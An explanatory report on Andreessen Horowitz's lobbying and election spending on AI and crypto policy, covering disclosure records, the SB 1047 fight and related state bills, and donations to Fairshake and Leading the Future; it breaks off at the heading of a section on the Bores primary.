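# Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying and political spending on AI policy

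## The firm, the disclosure rules and the federal lobbying record

Andreessen Horowitz is an American venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. It is usually called a16z, for the 16 letters between the "a" and the "z" in its name. Venture capital firms raise money from investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buy stakes in young companies, and profit if some of those companies later sell for a high price or go public. a16z has backed Meta, Lyft and Airbnb, among others. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) put the firm's assets at $90 billion in February 2026. A later Engadget article, *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, put them above $100 billion.

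Much of that money is in AI and cryptocurrency. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence on government, counts more than 142 AI companies in the portfolio, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and estimates that about 40% of the firm's new capital in 2026 is going into AI. In October 2026 a16z came first in an academic ranking of investors in American AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Leads AI Venture Ranking*, though the scores come from the ranking's own model and do not measure cash invested. Schwartz (2024) reported that the firm's separate crypto arm held $7.6 billion. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board. Federal rules on AI and digital assets therefore directly affect the value of what the firm and its founders own.

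### What the public records contain

American companies do not have to publish a single account of their political spending. Anyone who wants the total has to assemble it from several registers, which are hard to combine.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires quarterly reports on lobbying. A lobbying firm reports the income it received from each client, and an organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses. The filer gives the amount as a single good-faith estimate for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the issues, the chambers and agencies its staff contacted, and the lobbyists' names. For example, Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the AI OVERWATCH Act with the note "matters related to export controls and distillation", but does not show whether the company's lobbyists supported or opposed the bill, or which officials they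 met.

The Act also counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying, so a founder's phone call to a senator normally goes unreported. Andreessen sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and the Revolving Door Project argues that members can use their seats to press the industry's interests directly with the president.

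Election donations are recorded separately from lobbying. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the donors to candidates, parties and super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The FEC lists gifts from a16z and gifts from Marc Andreessen separately, but compilers often merge them, which has caused confusion over donations to the super PAC Leading the Future. Follow the Crypto, a website that tracks the industry's election money, lists $50 million to the super PAC under the firm's name. The Revolving Door Project credits a16z with $50 million and Andreessen personally with $25 million. But Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), which drew on the FEC filings, reports that each founder gave $12.5 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz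 Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports another $25 million from the two of them, bringing their personal donations to $50 million. The $50 million attributed to the firm is almost certainly the same money, so adding Andreessen's $25 million to it counts his donations twice.

A 501(c)(4) group, a nonprofit that may lobby and run issue advertising, generally does not have to name its donors. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, is one such group. Money from a16z or its founders could reach such a group without any public record naming them.

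OpenSecrets, a nonprofit, turns the LDA and FEC filings into searchable totals. Its tables are much easier to use than the original filings, but they can't recover what filers leave out. OpenSecrets also groups employees' donations under their employer, which can make partners' personal donations look like the firm's.

The firm pays for its lobbyists and has also given money to the crypto super PAC Fairshake. Its founders have given personal money to Leading the Future. The same dollar can appear in the records twice, for example as Andreessen's contribution and again as the super PAC's spending on advertising, so adding contributions to the committees' spending would count some money twice.

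### The lobbying totals

a16z began reporting its own federal lobbying in 2023 and spent $950,000 that year. For 2024, Axios (2025) gave $1.7 million, while The American Bazaar, relaying TechCrunch, gave $1.8 million.

The Revolving Door Project puts the firm's lobbying spending for 2023 to 2025 at $6.24 million. Subtracting $950,000 for 2023 and $1.8 million for 2024 leaves about $3.49 million for 2025, nearly double the year before. (With the lower figure for 2024, it would be $3.59 million.) The quarterly figures are consistent with this. Axios (2025) listed $650,000 for the first quarter and $790,000 for the second, or $1.44 million together. The American Bazaar gives $1.49 million for the same half-year. The $50,000 difference may come from a correction, because Congress.wiki, a site that compiles the filings, shows what looks like an amended second-quarter report. The firm passed $1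 million for the first time in the third quarter, according to TipRanks, again citing Axios. That leaves at most a little under $1 million for the fourth quarter.

The $6.24 million is the sum of a16z's own reports, with no outside lobbying firms' fees added on top. According to the Revolving Door Project, a16z paid five outside firms at least $1.76 million over those three years. If the $6.24 million were a16z's own reports plus those fees, its own reports for 2025 would total only $1.73 million, but it had already reported more than $2.4 million by the end of September.

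In the first quarter of 2026, a16z reported $660,000 in lobbying expenses. Five outside firms reported a total of $385,000 in fees from a16z: $120,000 for Miller Strategies, $80,000 each for BGR Government Affairs, Cornerstone Government Affairs and Mehlman Consulting, and $25,000 for Zero Mile Strategies. The two figures add up to $1.045 million, but this sum counts the fees twice if a16z's $660,000 already includes them.

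That sum is very probably wrong because it counts the fees to outside firms twice. The LDA requires an organisation that lobbies on its own behalf to estimate its total lobbying expenses, including fees to hired lobbyists. The hired firms then report the same payments as income. On this reading, a16z spent $660,000 in the quarter, with $385,000 going to outside firms and $275,000 to its own staff and other lobbying expenses. Some doubt remains because the form doesn't separate staff costs from fees to hired firms, so it would be hard to tell from the filing alone if a filer had wrongly left the fees out.

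Counts that add outside firms' fees to companies' own lobbying totals can be much higher than counts that do not. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The companies' own second-quarter totals add up to $4.42 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Outside firms' fees are the most likely explanation for the gap.

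### Why the AI share cannot be separated out

The $660,000 covers everything the firm lobbied on, because each report gives a single dollar total with no breakdown by issue. The LDA form's fixed list of general issue codes includes taxes, trade and defence, but not AI. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that companies lobbying on AI choose a related code and write "artificial intelligence" in the free-text field below it. Anthropic entered AI matters under seven codes, from computing to labour, in its second-quarter report.

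This matters a lot for a16z but hardly at all for Anthropic, since nearly everything on Anthropic's list concerns AI. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*, a16z's first registration covered securities and commodities law, digital assets and stablecoins (crypto tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar). A second registration added AI legislation, food and drug law, and Medicare. The firm's lobbyists later contacted the Food and Drug Administration, the health department, and the White House and its science office. In the third quarter of 2023, a16z added the annual defence authorisation bill to its list, The American Bazaar reported. Later filings also cover anti-money-laundering proposals.

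Some compilers publish a breakdown by issue anyway. Congress.wiki divides each filing's amount evenly among the issues in it, which gives a bill that came up in one meeting the same weight as a campaign that ran all quarter. Its profile of a16z lists banking rules, crypto and tax as the firm's lobbying issues, but not AI. The Revolving Door Project uses the same disclosures and puts AI first. Readers can't check either emphasis against the amount spent on each issue. Crypto probably took the larger share at the start, given what the first registration covered, but that is a guess about priorities.

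Headcounts have the same problem, because someone who lobbied on stablecoins all year and on AI once counts as an AI lobbyist. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 42 lobbyists who worked on AI for a16z in 2025, compared with 91 for the US Chamber of Commerce, 55 for Meta, 45 for Google and 28 for Nvidia. That is a large number for an investment firm, though most of the 42 must have worked for outside firms, since a16z's own team is small.

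### The Washington office

Collin McCune is the firm's chief lobbyist in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), which also reports that senior White House and Republican congressional aides regularly call the firm before other outsiders. McCune previously worked in the House of Representatives. ProPublica lists him as working for Representative Bill Shuster, a Republican, in 2013 and 2014, then in director-level posts with the Transportation Committee until 2018, the Rules Committee until 2019 and the Financial Services Committee until 2022. The Financial Services Committee has jurisdiction over much of the law on digital assets, and the firm's lobbying registration took effect within months of his leaving it.

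Another early in-house lobbyist, Colin Rom, had worked for Senator Richard Burr, the White House budget office and the Food and Drug Administration, experience that fits the health items in the filings. In January 2025 the firm hired Josh Arnold, a former deputy chief of staff to Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis. The firm's policy leaders come from both parties, according to The American Bazaar, although both founders backed Donald Trump in 2024. Later in 2025 Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser in the Biden White House, joined as a senior adviser on AI, cybersecurity and defence-related investing.

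The outside firms give Andreessen Horowitz a wider range of contacts. BGR Government Affairs' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect in March 2025 and covers AI and digital assets. It lists seven lobbyists, including a former aide to Paul Ryan who later ran the staff of the House Financial Services Committee, a former banking counsel to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, and a former adviser at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one of the two agencies that have competed for authority over crypto. Other firms each work on a single issue. Raab Government Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026) covers the crypto market-structure bill and lists one lobbyist, a former policy director to Senator Mitch McConnell. Zero Mile Strategies works on acquisition reform, and the law firm McDermott works on AI in healthcare.

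a16z also works through coalitions, whose spending does not appear under its name. The American Innovators Network, a group launched in 2025 with a16z as a member, paid a lobbying firm $10,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to press for preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws on AI. The Revolving Door Project also lists a16z as a partner of the Chamber of Progress, a group that lobbies Congress for the technology industry. The firm belongs to the AI Infrastructure Coalition as well, next to Meta, Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil. That group formed in November 2025 and had not yet appeared in any lobbying disclosure when Tanglis and O'Grady wrote. The LDA does reach some way into such groups: a registrant must name any outside entity that puts more than $5,000 a quarter into its lobbying and also takes part in or supervises the work. A member that only pays its dues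 can stay off the form.

### How the totals compare

No other venture capital firm spends nearly as much as a16z on registered lobbying. In the first half of 2025, a16z spent up to $1.49 million, while General Catalyst spent $500,000 and Sequoia Capital $120,000, according to The American Bazaar. The National Venture Capital Association, the trade group for the whole industry, spent $1.40 million.

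Andreessen Horowitz's federal lobbying spending looks smaller next to that of the technology companies, and its position among them has fallen. The table shows the amount each company reported for itself, in millions of dollars.

| Period | a16z | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.44–1.49 | 1.18 | 1.27 | about 14.0 |
| All of 2025 | about 3.49 | 2.99 | 3.1 | 26.29 |
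| First quarter of 2026 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 1.56 | about 7.0 |

The full-year figures for Meta and OpenAI come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and Anthropic's comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's figure for the first half of 2025 is its annual total minus the third- and fourth-quarter figures in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Its figure for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the 15% fall that Stan reported for the second quarter. The OpenAI figures exclude $150,000 that its nonprofit arm reported separately in mid-2025.

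In 2024 a16z spent about as much on lobbying as OpenAI, whose spending *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) puts at $1.76 million. In the first quarter of 2025 a16z outspent both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its spending was almost the same in the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI spent $1.02 million and Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than twice a16z's total, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter OpenAI's spending rose to $1.2 million and Anthropic's to $1.97 million. Axios did not include a16z in its round-up of that quarter. Meta still spent far more than any of them in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

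These figures do not directly measure influence. The American Bazaar points to Founders Fund, a venture firm that reports little or no federal lobbying but has people from its circle in senior government posts. For the 2026 midterms, a16z itself gave Fairshake $47.5 million, more than seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the three years before.

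## The case for and against the firm's campaign, and the fight over SB 1047

In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced that a16z would support political candidates for the first time and would judge them on technology alone. He argued that startups needed their own voice in Washington because the largest technology companies already had plenty of influence there and used it to protect their monopolies. He wanted AI to be subject to existing law without government "regulating math, FLOPs" or research methods. FLOPs are a computer's arithmetic operations, and lawmakers often use the number performed in training as a rough measure of how powerful a model is.

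Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called startups "Little Tech" and made defending them the firm's only political cause. They argued that big companies start as challengers and later lobby for rules that new rivals cannot meet, which economists call regulatory capture. The firm's founders promised to back politicians who support startups and oppose those who don't, whatever their party.

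### The firm's argument about AI law

The firm's staff turned this into a position on AI law that starts from the cost of compliance. Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the firm, argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a new rule, while a startup must take people away from its product. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) concludes that rules on building models give large companies another advantage. It is hard to dispute that fixed costs weigh more on small firms, but legislators can exempt those firms with a threshold, so the argument matters only if the threshold is badly set. a16z distrusts thresholds based on training cost or computing power. In a discussion that a16z published, Guido Appenzeller called a law of this kind a time bomb, and Perault proposed looking at a company's market presence instead.

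Perault wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI, not regulate how companies build models. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, he writes, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how companies make hammers. This approach works well for fraud or discrimination, where a victim can sue and a prosecutor can find the culprit. It works much less well for a biological attack, because a conviction cannot undo mass deaths and the threat of one may not deter the attacker.

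The firm has since partly addressed that objection in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which proposes a federal office to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological attacks or evading human control. It would also have developers of the more powerful base models publish a short list of facts: who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and licence. None of the plan's nine pillars requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

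Perault (2025) argues in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that different laws in different states would multiply the cost. He wants Congress to set the rules for designing and building models, and the states to keep enforcing their laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. He adds that if American developers spend their time on state compliance, users will turn to Chinese products, and he cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 model release as proof that this is already happening. This is weak evidence. No state had a law in force at the time on the development of the most powerful models, so state rules cannot explain how DeepSeek caught up.

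### The critics' argument

Critics think the firm presents its own interests as the public's. Tech Policy Press answered Horowitz's post by describing the firm's aim as almost untaxed venture profits and almost unregulated venture portfolios. The firm has a clear financial interest, because its stakes are worth more if its companies avoid the cost of a rule. If one of those companies' products hurts people, they bear the harm unless a court makes the company pay, and the firm can lose no more than it invested.

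Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and the firm has stakes in OpenAI and xAI. These are the kind of large companies that startups supposedly need protection from, which makes the Little Tech label awkward. Still, Meta had released its large models with open weights, so anyone could download and modify the trained parameters, and many startups build on such models. The interests of Meta and startups may therefore have coincided on SB 1047.

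*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the public-harm case. Written for The Midas Project, a watchdog group, it surveys 18 of the firm's investments. These include companion apps linked to suicide, a platform hosting thousands of deepfake models, and gambling and financial companies accused of breaking or dodging the law. One company, Doublespeed, received $1 million from an a16z programme. It uses racks of real phones to run thousands of fake social media accounts, so that AI-generated advertisements look like posts by ordinary people. Its founder said on a podcast that some of the supplement advertising he had previously worked on should probably be illegal. a16z did not respond to Johnston's request for comment.

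Johnston chose the firm's "most notorious" investments and argues that they show a pattern of behaviour, though he says the survey does not cover the whole portfolio. A list chosen for notoriety cannot show how common such companies are among the firm's investments. In its defence, the firm says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it gains nothing from products that collapse in scandal. But nearly everything on the list is a harmful *use* of AI, which a16z says the law should punish, and SB 1047 would not have covered a phone farm, for example.

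The survey is therefore more relevant to other bills. From 2025 to mid-2026, a16z paid the California lobbying firm Axiom Advisors $360,000 to work on AI bills, according to the Revolving Door Project. Axiom lobbied against AB 1018, on automated decision systems, and AB 1064, a child-safety bill, both about AI products' effects on people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064. a16z argues that the bill would have cut teenagers off from useful tools, and proposes parental controls, clear disclosures and protocols for users who mention suicide. So the firm supports some rules on use, but it has also paid to fight stricter ones.

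### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

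The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, put most of the duties on the developer. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. It also had to hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

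Wiener amended the bill heavily in August 2024. The table compares the June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described it, with the final text.

| | June 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same |
| Fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3×10^25 operations, no minimum cost | At least 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
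| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Shutdown duty | Any covered model, plus modified copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
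| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the final penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists another large change, the removal of the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

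### What a16z did and claimed

a16z fought the bill in public and through lobbyists. It published an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", as Fortune (2024) reported, and a podcast in which its partner Anjney Midha made the case against the bill and told listeners what they could do about it. It also paid Axiom Advisors $129,750 in 2023 and 2024, which the Revolving Door Project attributes to lobbying against SB 1047. Some of that money may have gone to other work, since the bill did not exist until February 2024, though Wiener had published an outline the September before. In any case the sum is small next to the $1.7 million or more that the firm spent on federal lobbying in 2024 alone.

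Wiener replied by letter to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator on 1 July, and a16z answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. Wiener and a16z disagreed about what the bill meant, and each was wrong on some points.

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) objected most strongly to Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The bill's perjury penalty required a knowing lie, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not qualify. a16z had said that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases", and introduced its podcast by warning that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could mean jail for perjury. That warning was alarming but much closer to the bill's text. In its reply, a16z (2024) accepted that Wiener was generally right about intent, but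 argued that officers would still hesitate to swear to estimates as vague as the "magnitude" of a possible harm. The August amendments resolved the dispute by removing the perjury penalty.

**Civil liability.** Wiener wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that under SB 1047 only the Attorney General could sue, and only after a catastrophe. He overstated how narrow the bill was, and a16z was right that it created new liability. According to Calvin's summary, the bill did not limit civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk until the August amendments. Even the final text allowed penalties when a violation caused ordinary bodily harm or property damage.

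a16z's letter is weakest on startups. It says early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence is that several have raised more than that, which doesn't show that they spent it on one model. It also names three models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, that had passed 3×10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Companies had trained these three from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied instead, and according to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached it. The firm also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but the bill placed its duties on developers, and a small modification did not make someone a developer.

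a16z's worry about the future had more substance. The letter cites an estimate that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would soon carry many models past 10^26. The $100 million minimum would still have protected cheaper ones, and only the legislature could have changed it.

Y Combinator said SB 1047 would drive companies out of California, and a16z made similar claims. Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. a16z pointed out that the bill contained no such wording. The final bill's definition of a developer doesn't mention doing business in California either, so courts would probably have had to decide how far the law reached.

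Wiener said that the bill's shutdown requirement, the "kill switch", had never applied to open-weight models that were no longer under the developer's control. a16z replied that the text made this exception only for modified copies, not for the covered model itself. The June wording supports a16z's reading, and the August amendments extended the exception to the covered model.

*Lies and deception*, a commentary on the firm's campaign, calls it "as misleading as it gets". That is fair about the startup claims but too harsh about the rest, because the firm's reading of the shutdown and civil liability provisions was closer to the text than the description given by the bill's author. The commentary also traces how inaccurate claims spread. Representative Nancy Pelosi cited statements by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then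 cited Pelosi and the other members in its letter of opposition.

### A startup that spends $2 million

Suppose a startup spends $2 million on computing to fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on the startup's own data. SB 1047 does not apply to anyone if the original model is below either of the two thresholds, as every open-weight model available in 2024 was.

If the original is a covered model, the startup becomes a developer under the final text only when its own fine-tuning uses at least 3×10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. It has spent a fifth of that amount, so it has no duties and doesn't need a safety protocol, an auditor or filings.

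The June version had no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so coverage depended only on computing power. The bill's thresholds imply a rough price of $100 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, $2 million buys 2×10^24 operations, one-fifteenth of the fine-tuning threshold, so the June version would not have covered the startup either. It could have covered the startup later if computing became 15 times cheaper, but the $10 million minimum removed that possibility.

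The firm's better reply is that the company that made the original model could be liable for what others do with it. The startup may have no duties itself, but it needs someone to publish a model it can adapt. The final text is muddled on the original developer's liability. It extends that developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", but it defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the startup's $2 million copy. It looks like a drafting mistake, because it would make the original developer responsible for expensive changes to its model but not for cheap ones.

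Even on the literal reading, the original developer could not ignore fine-tuning. It had to assess the risks of later modifications as part of its safety protocol, and the bill counted harms that the original model had "materially enabled". A developer cannot take back weights once people have downloaded them, and a user can sometimes remove the safeguards cheaply. A cautious company might therefore have kept its weights private.

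a16z came closest to this argument when it warned that startups could lose access to a model if the Attorney General had it shut down, and noted that Meta was withholding a new model from the European Union because of regulation there. The shutdown warning does not fit a startup that has its own downloaded copy. The Meta example fits better, and a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* later argued that uncertainty about regulation was already discouraging open releases.

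Supporters of the bill replied that the developer owed only reasonable care and was not liable if its model had made no real difference to the attacker. If a model really could help someone kill thousands of people, they said, the bill was meant to keep its weights private. The disagreement is over how many safe models companies would have withheld out of caution, and there is no data on that because SB 1047 never took effect.

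### The veto

The Senate passed an early version of the bill 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly later passed the bill 49–15, and the Senate approved the final version 29–9. Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

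Only Newsom's point about use matches the firm's case. His point about size contradicts it, because a16z had complained that the bill would cover too many small developers, and Newsom complained that it missed them. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the senator's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

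In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that required developers of the most powerful models to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. It applied its heaviest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It had no shutdown requirement and did not forbid the release of risky models. a16z paid Axiom Advisors to lobby against this bill too, but Newsom signed it in September 2025. The revenue threshold largely addressed the firm's complaint about startups and resembled the market-based test that Perault had suggested. The firm's remaining objection was to states regulating how companies develop models at all.

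New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also set safety rules for developers of the most powerful models. a16z lobbied on it directly and paid the firm Patrick B. Jenkins & Associates another $50,000 to lobby on it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much narrower version in December 2025. The Revolving Door Project attributes the narrowing to lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others, though it is hard to tell how much of it was due to a16z alone. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, later became a target of the Leading the Future network. In the first two months of 2026, a16z paid Jenkins another $20,000 to lobby on AI bills, including one on chatbots and minors.

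These payments are modest. From 2023 to mid-2026, the known fees to outside lobbyists in California and New York totaled about $560,000. In Texas, which publishes lobbyists' pay in ranges, the firm paid less than $66,720 in 2025.

a16z's position in Illinois is less clear. Two groups with ties to the firm took different sides on SB 315, the state's equivalent of New York's RAISE Act. Build American AI, part of the Leading the Future network, posted in support of the bill, while the American Innovators Network criticised it. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck, suggested that a16z was trying to hedge its bets. That is possible, but both groups have other backers, and an industry that expects to lose in one state may prefer a bill that copies New York's to one that adds new requirements. a16z had its own lobbyists in Illinois in 2025 and 2026, though the Revolving Door Project's profile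 lists no position on SB 315 for the firm itself. By July 2026, Governor J.B. Pritzker had said that he would sign the bill.

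## Election spending through Fairshake and Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders have put far more money into federal elections than the firm has paid to lobbyists. Most of the election money went to two super PAC networks: Fairshake, which works for the crypto industry, and Leading the Future, which works for the AI industry and copied Fairshake's methods.

### The Fairshake model

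Fairshake gets most of its money from a16z and two crypto companies, Coinbase and Ripple. It passes that money to two affiliates: Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, also lists the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a 501(c)(4) group, as part of the network.

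Fairshake's model starts with a very large fund, announced long before the election. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the network then uses the money to punish candidates who oppose the rules it wants and to support allies and possible allies in both parties. Its advertisements typically do not mention crypto. Few voters choose a candidate based on crypto rules, so advertisements about other issues probably sway more votes. The fund may also influence politicians whose races Fairshake never enters, because they know it could spend against them later.

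Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat and longtime critic of crypto. Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Fairshake had $64 million left from that election, and White reported that it had since raised another $129 million.

### What the firm and its founders gave

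a16z gave $47 million to crypto super PACs for the 2024 election and $47.5 million to Fairshake for 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives a much higher figure for 2024, $70 million, and attributes it to the two founders. The difference is probably a matter of timing. On 6 November 2024, the day after the election, a16z gave more than $23 million to crypto super PACs, according to Coinlive, a crypto news site relaying The New York Times.

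The $47.5 million figure for 2026 very probably includes the November 2024 gift. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* shows only $23.8 million going to Fairshake from AI companies and investors in the 2026 cycle, about half of the $47.5 million. The Times also put a16z's total giving for 2024 at about $63 million, which is too low to include the full $70 million reported by the Brennan Center. Adding the $70 million to the $47.5 million would therefore count the gift twice. The total for both elections is about $94.5 million.

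In May 2026 The New York Times counted $115.5 million in federal donations from the firm and its founders for the midterms. The Latin Times reported that this made them the largest known donors at the time, ahead of George Soros at $102.9 million and Elon Musk at $85 million. The table combines the Times amounts reported by Engadget with the FEC record for Leading the Future, and the last row shows the remainder.

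| Recipient | Amount | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50.0 million | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each |
| Fairshake | $47.5 million | a16z |
| MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC | $12.0 million | a16z and its founders |
| Republican National Committee | $0.9 million | Andreessen |
| Other committees and candidates | about $5.1 million | Various |

Follow the Crypto lists many of the smaller gifts, including some from other a16z partners and staff. The largest of these is $1.75 million to SLF PAC, which supports Senate Republicans. The Republican Senate and House campaign committees received $479,534 and $167,950, respectively, and the Democratic Senate campaign committee received $188,600. Dozens of gifts, usually of a few thousand dollars each, went to individual members of Congress from both parties. The site shows only $6 million for MAGA Inc. and $123,900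 for the Republican National Committee, but its entries stop at the end of March, so later gifts may explain the gap.

The founders promised to judge politicians on technology alone, regardless of party. Their gifts to individual candidates roughly fit that promise, but their larger gifts to party groups do not. Pro-Trump and Republican committees received about $15 million, roughly 80 times as much as the Democratic Senate committee.

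Later filings show little change in the founders' support for Leading the Future, which reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its post-election report filed on 3 December, shows that it spent $471.2 million during 2026 and had $3.5 million left. It received $9.9 million from 15 October to 23 November. The Times's count could not include any gifts made after May, so $115.5 million is a minimum for the whole cycle.

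### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a planned $100 million from backers including Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates of both parties in federal and state races and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its main policy aim is a single federal framework for AI that would override state laws. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say this framework would create jobs and protect users, and that rapid development is crucial in the race against China.

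Leading the Future's lead committee collects the donations and passes much of the money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It also gave $5 million to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) group, and $3 million to a state committee in Florida. In October 2026, a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* notes that the network shares a strategist with Fairshake. The network also uses the same kind of advertising as Fairshake. For example, The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad for the Texas congressional candidate Chris Gober that did not mention AI.

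The network announced a much higher total than the sums in its FEC filings. In April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its lead committee had reported only $50.3 million by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS, and $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

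Donations to the affiliates add little to the network's total. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and Lonsdale Enterprises gave American Mission $250,000. Citation Needed's total for the network is $80.8 million, but this double-counts $5 million that Leading the Future raised and then transferred to Think Big. Without the transfer, disclosed donations come to about $76 million.

That leaves at least $64 million of the announced money unaccounted for in the FEC's donor records. Some of it may have been pledges. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Some may also have gone to Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

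Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and again on 11 February 2026. Transformer links each of the four gifts to an FEC record naming one of the two men, which confirms that the $50 million sometimes credited to the firm is their personal money. The two founders supplied about two-thirds of the network's disclosed donations, and Brockman and his wife Anna supplied almost all the rest.

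Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

### The Bores primary

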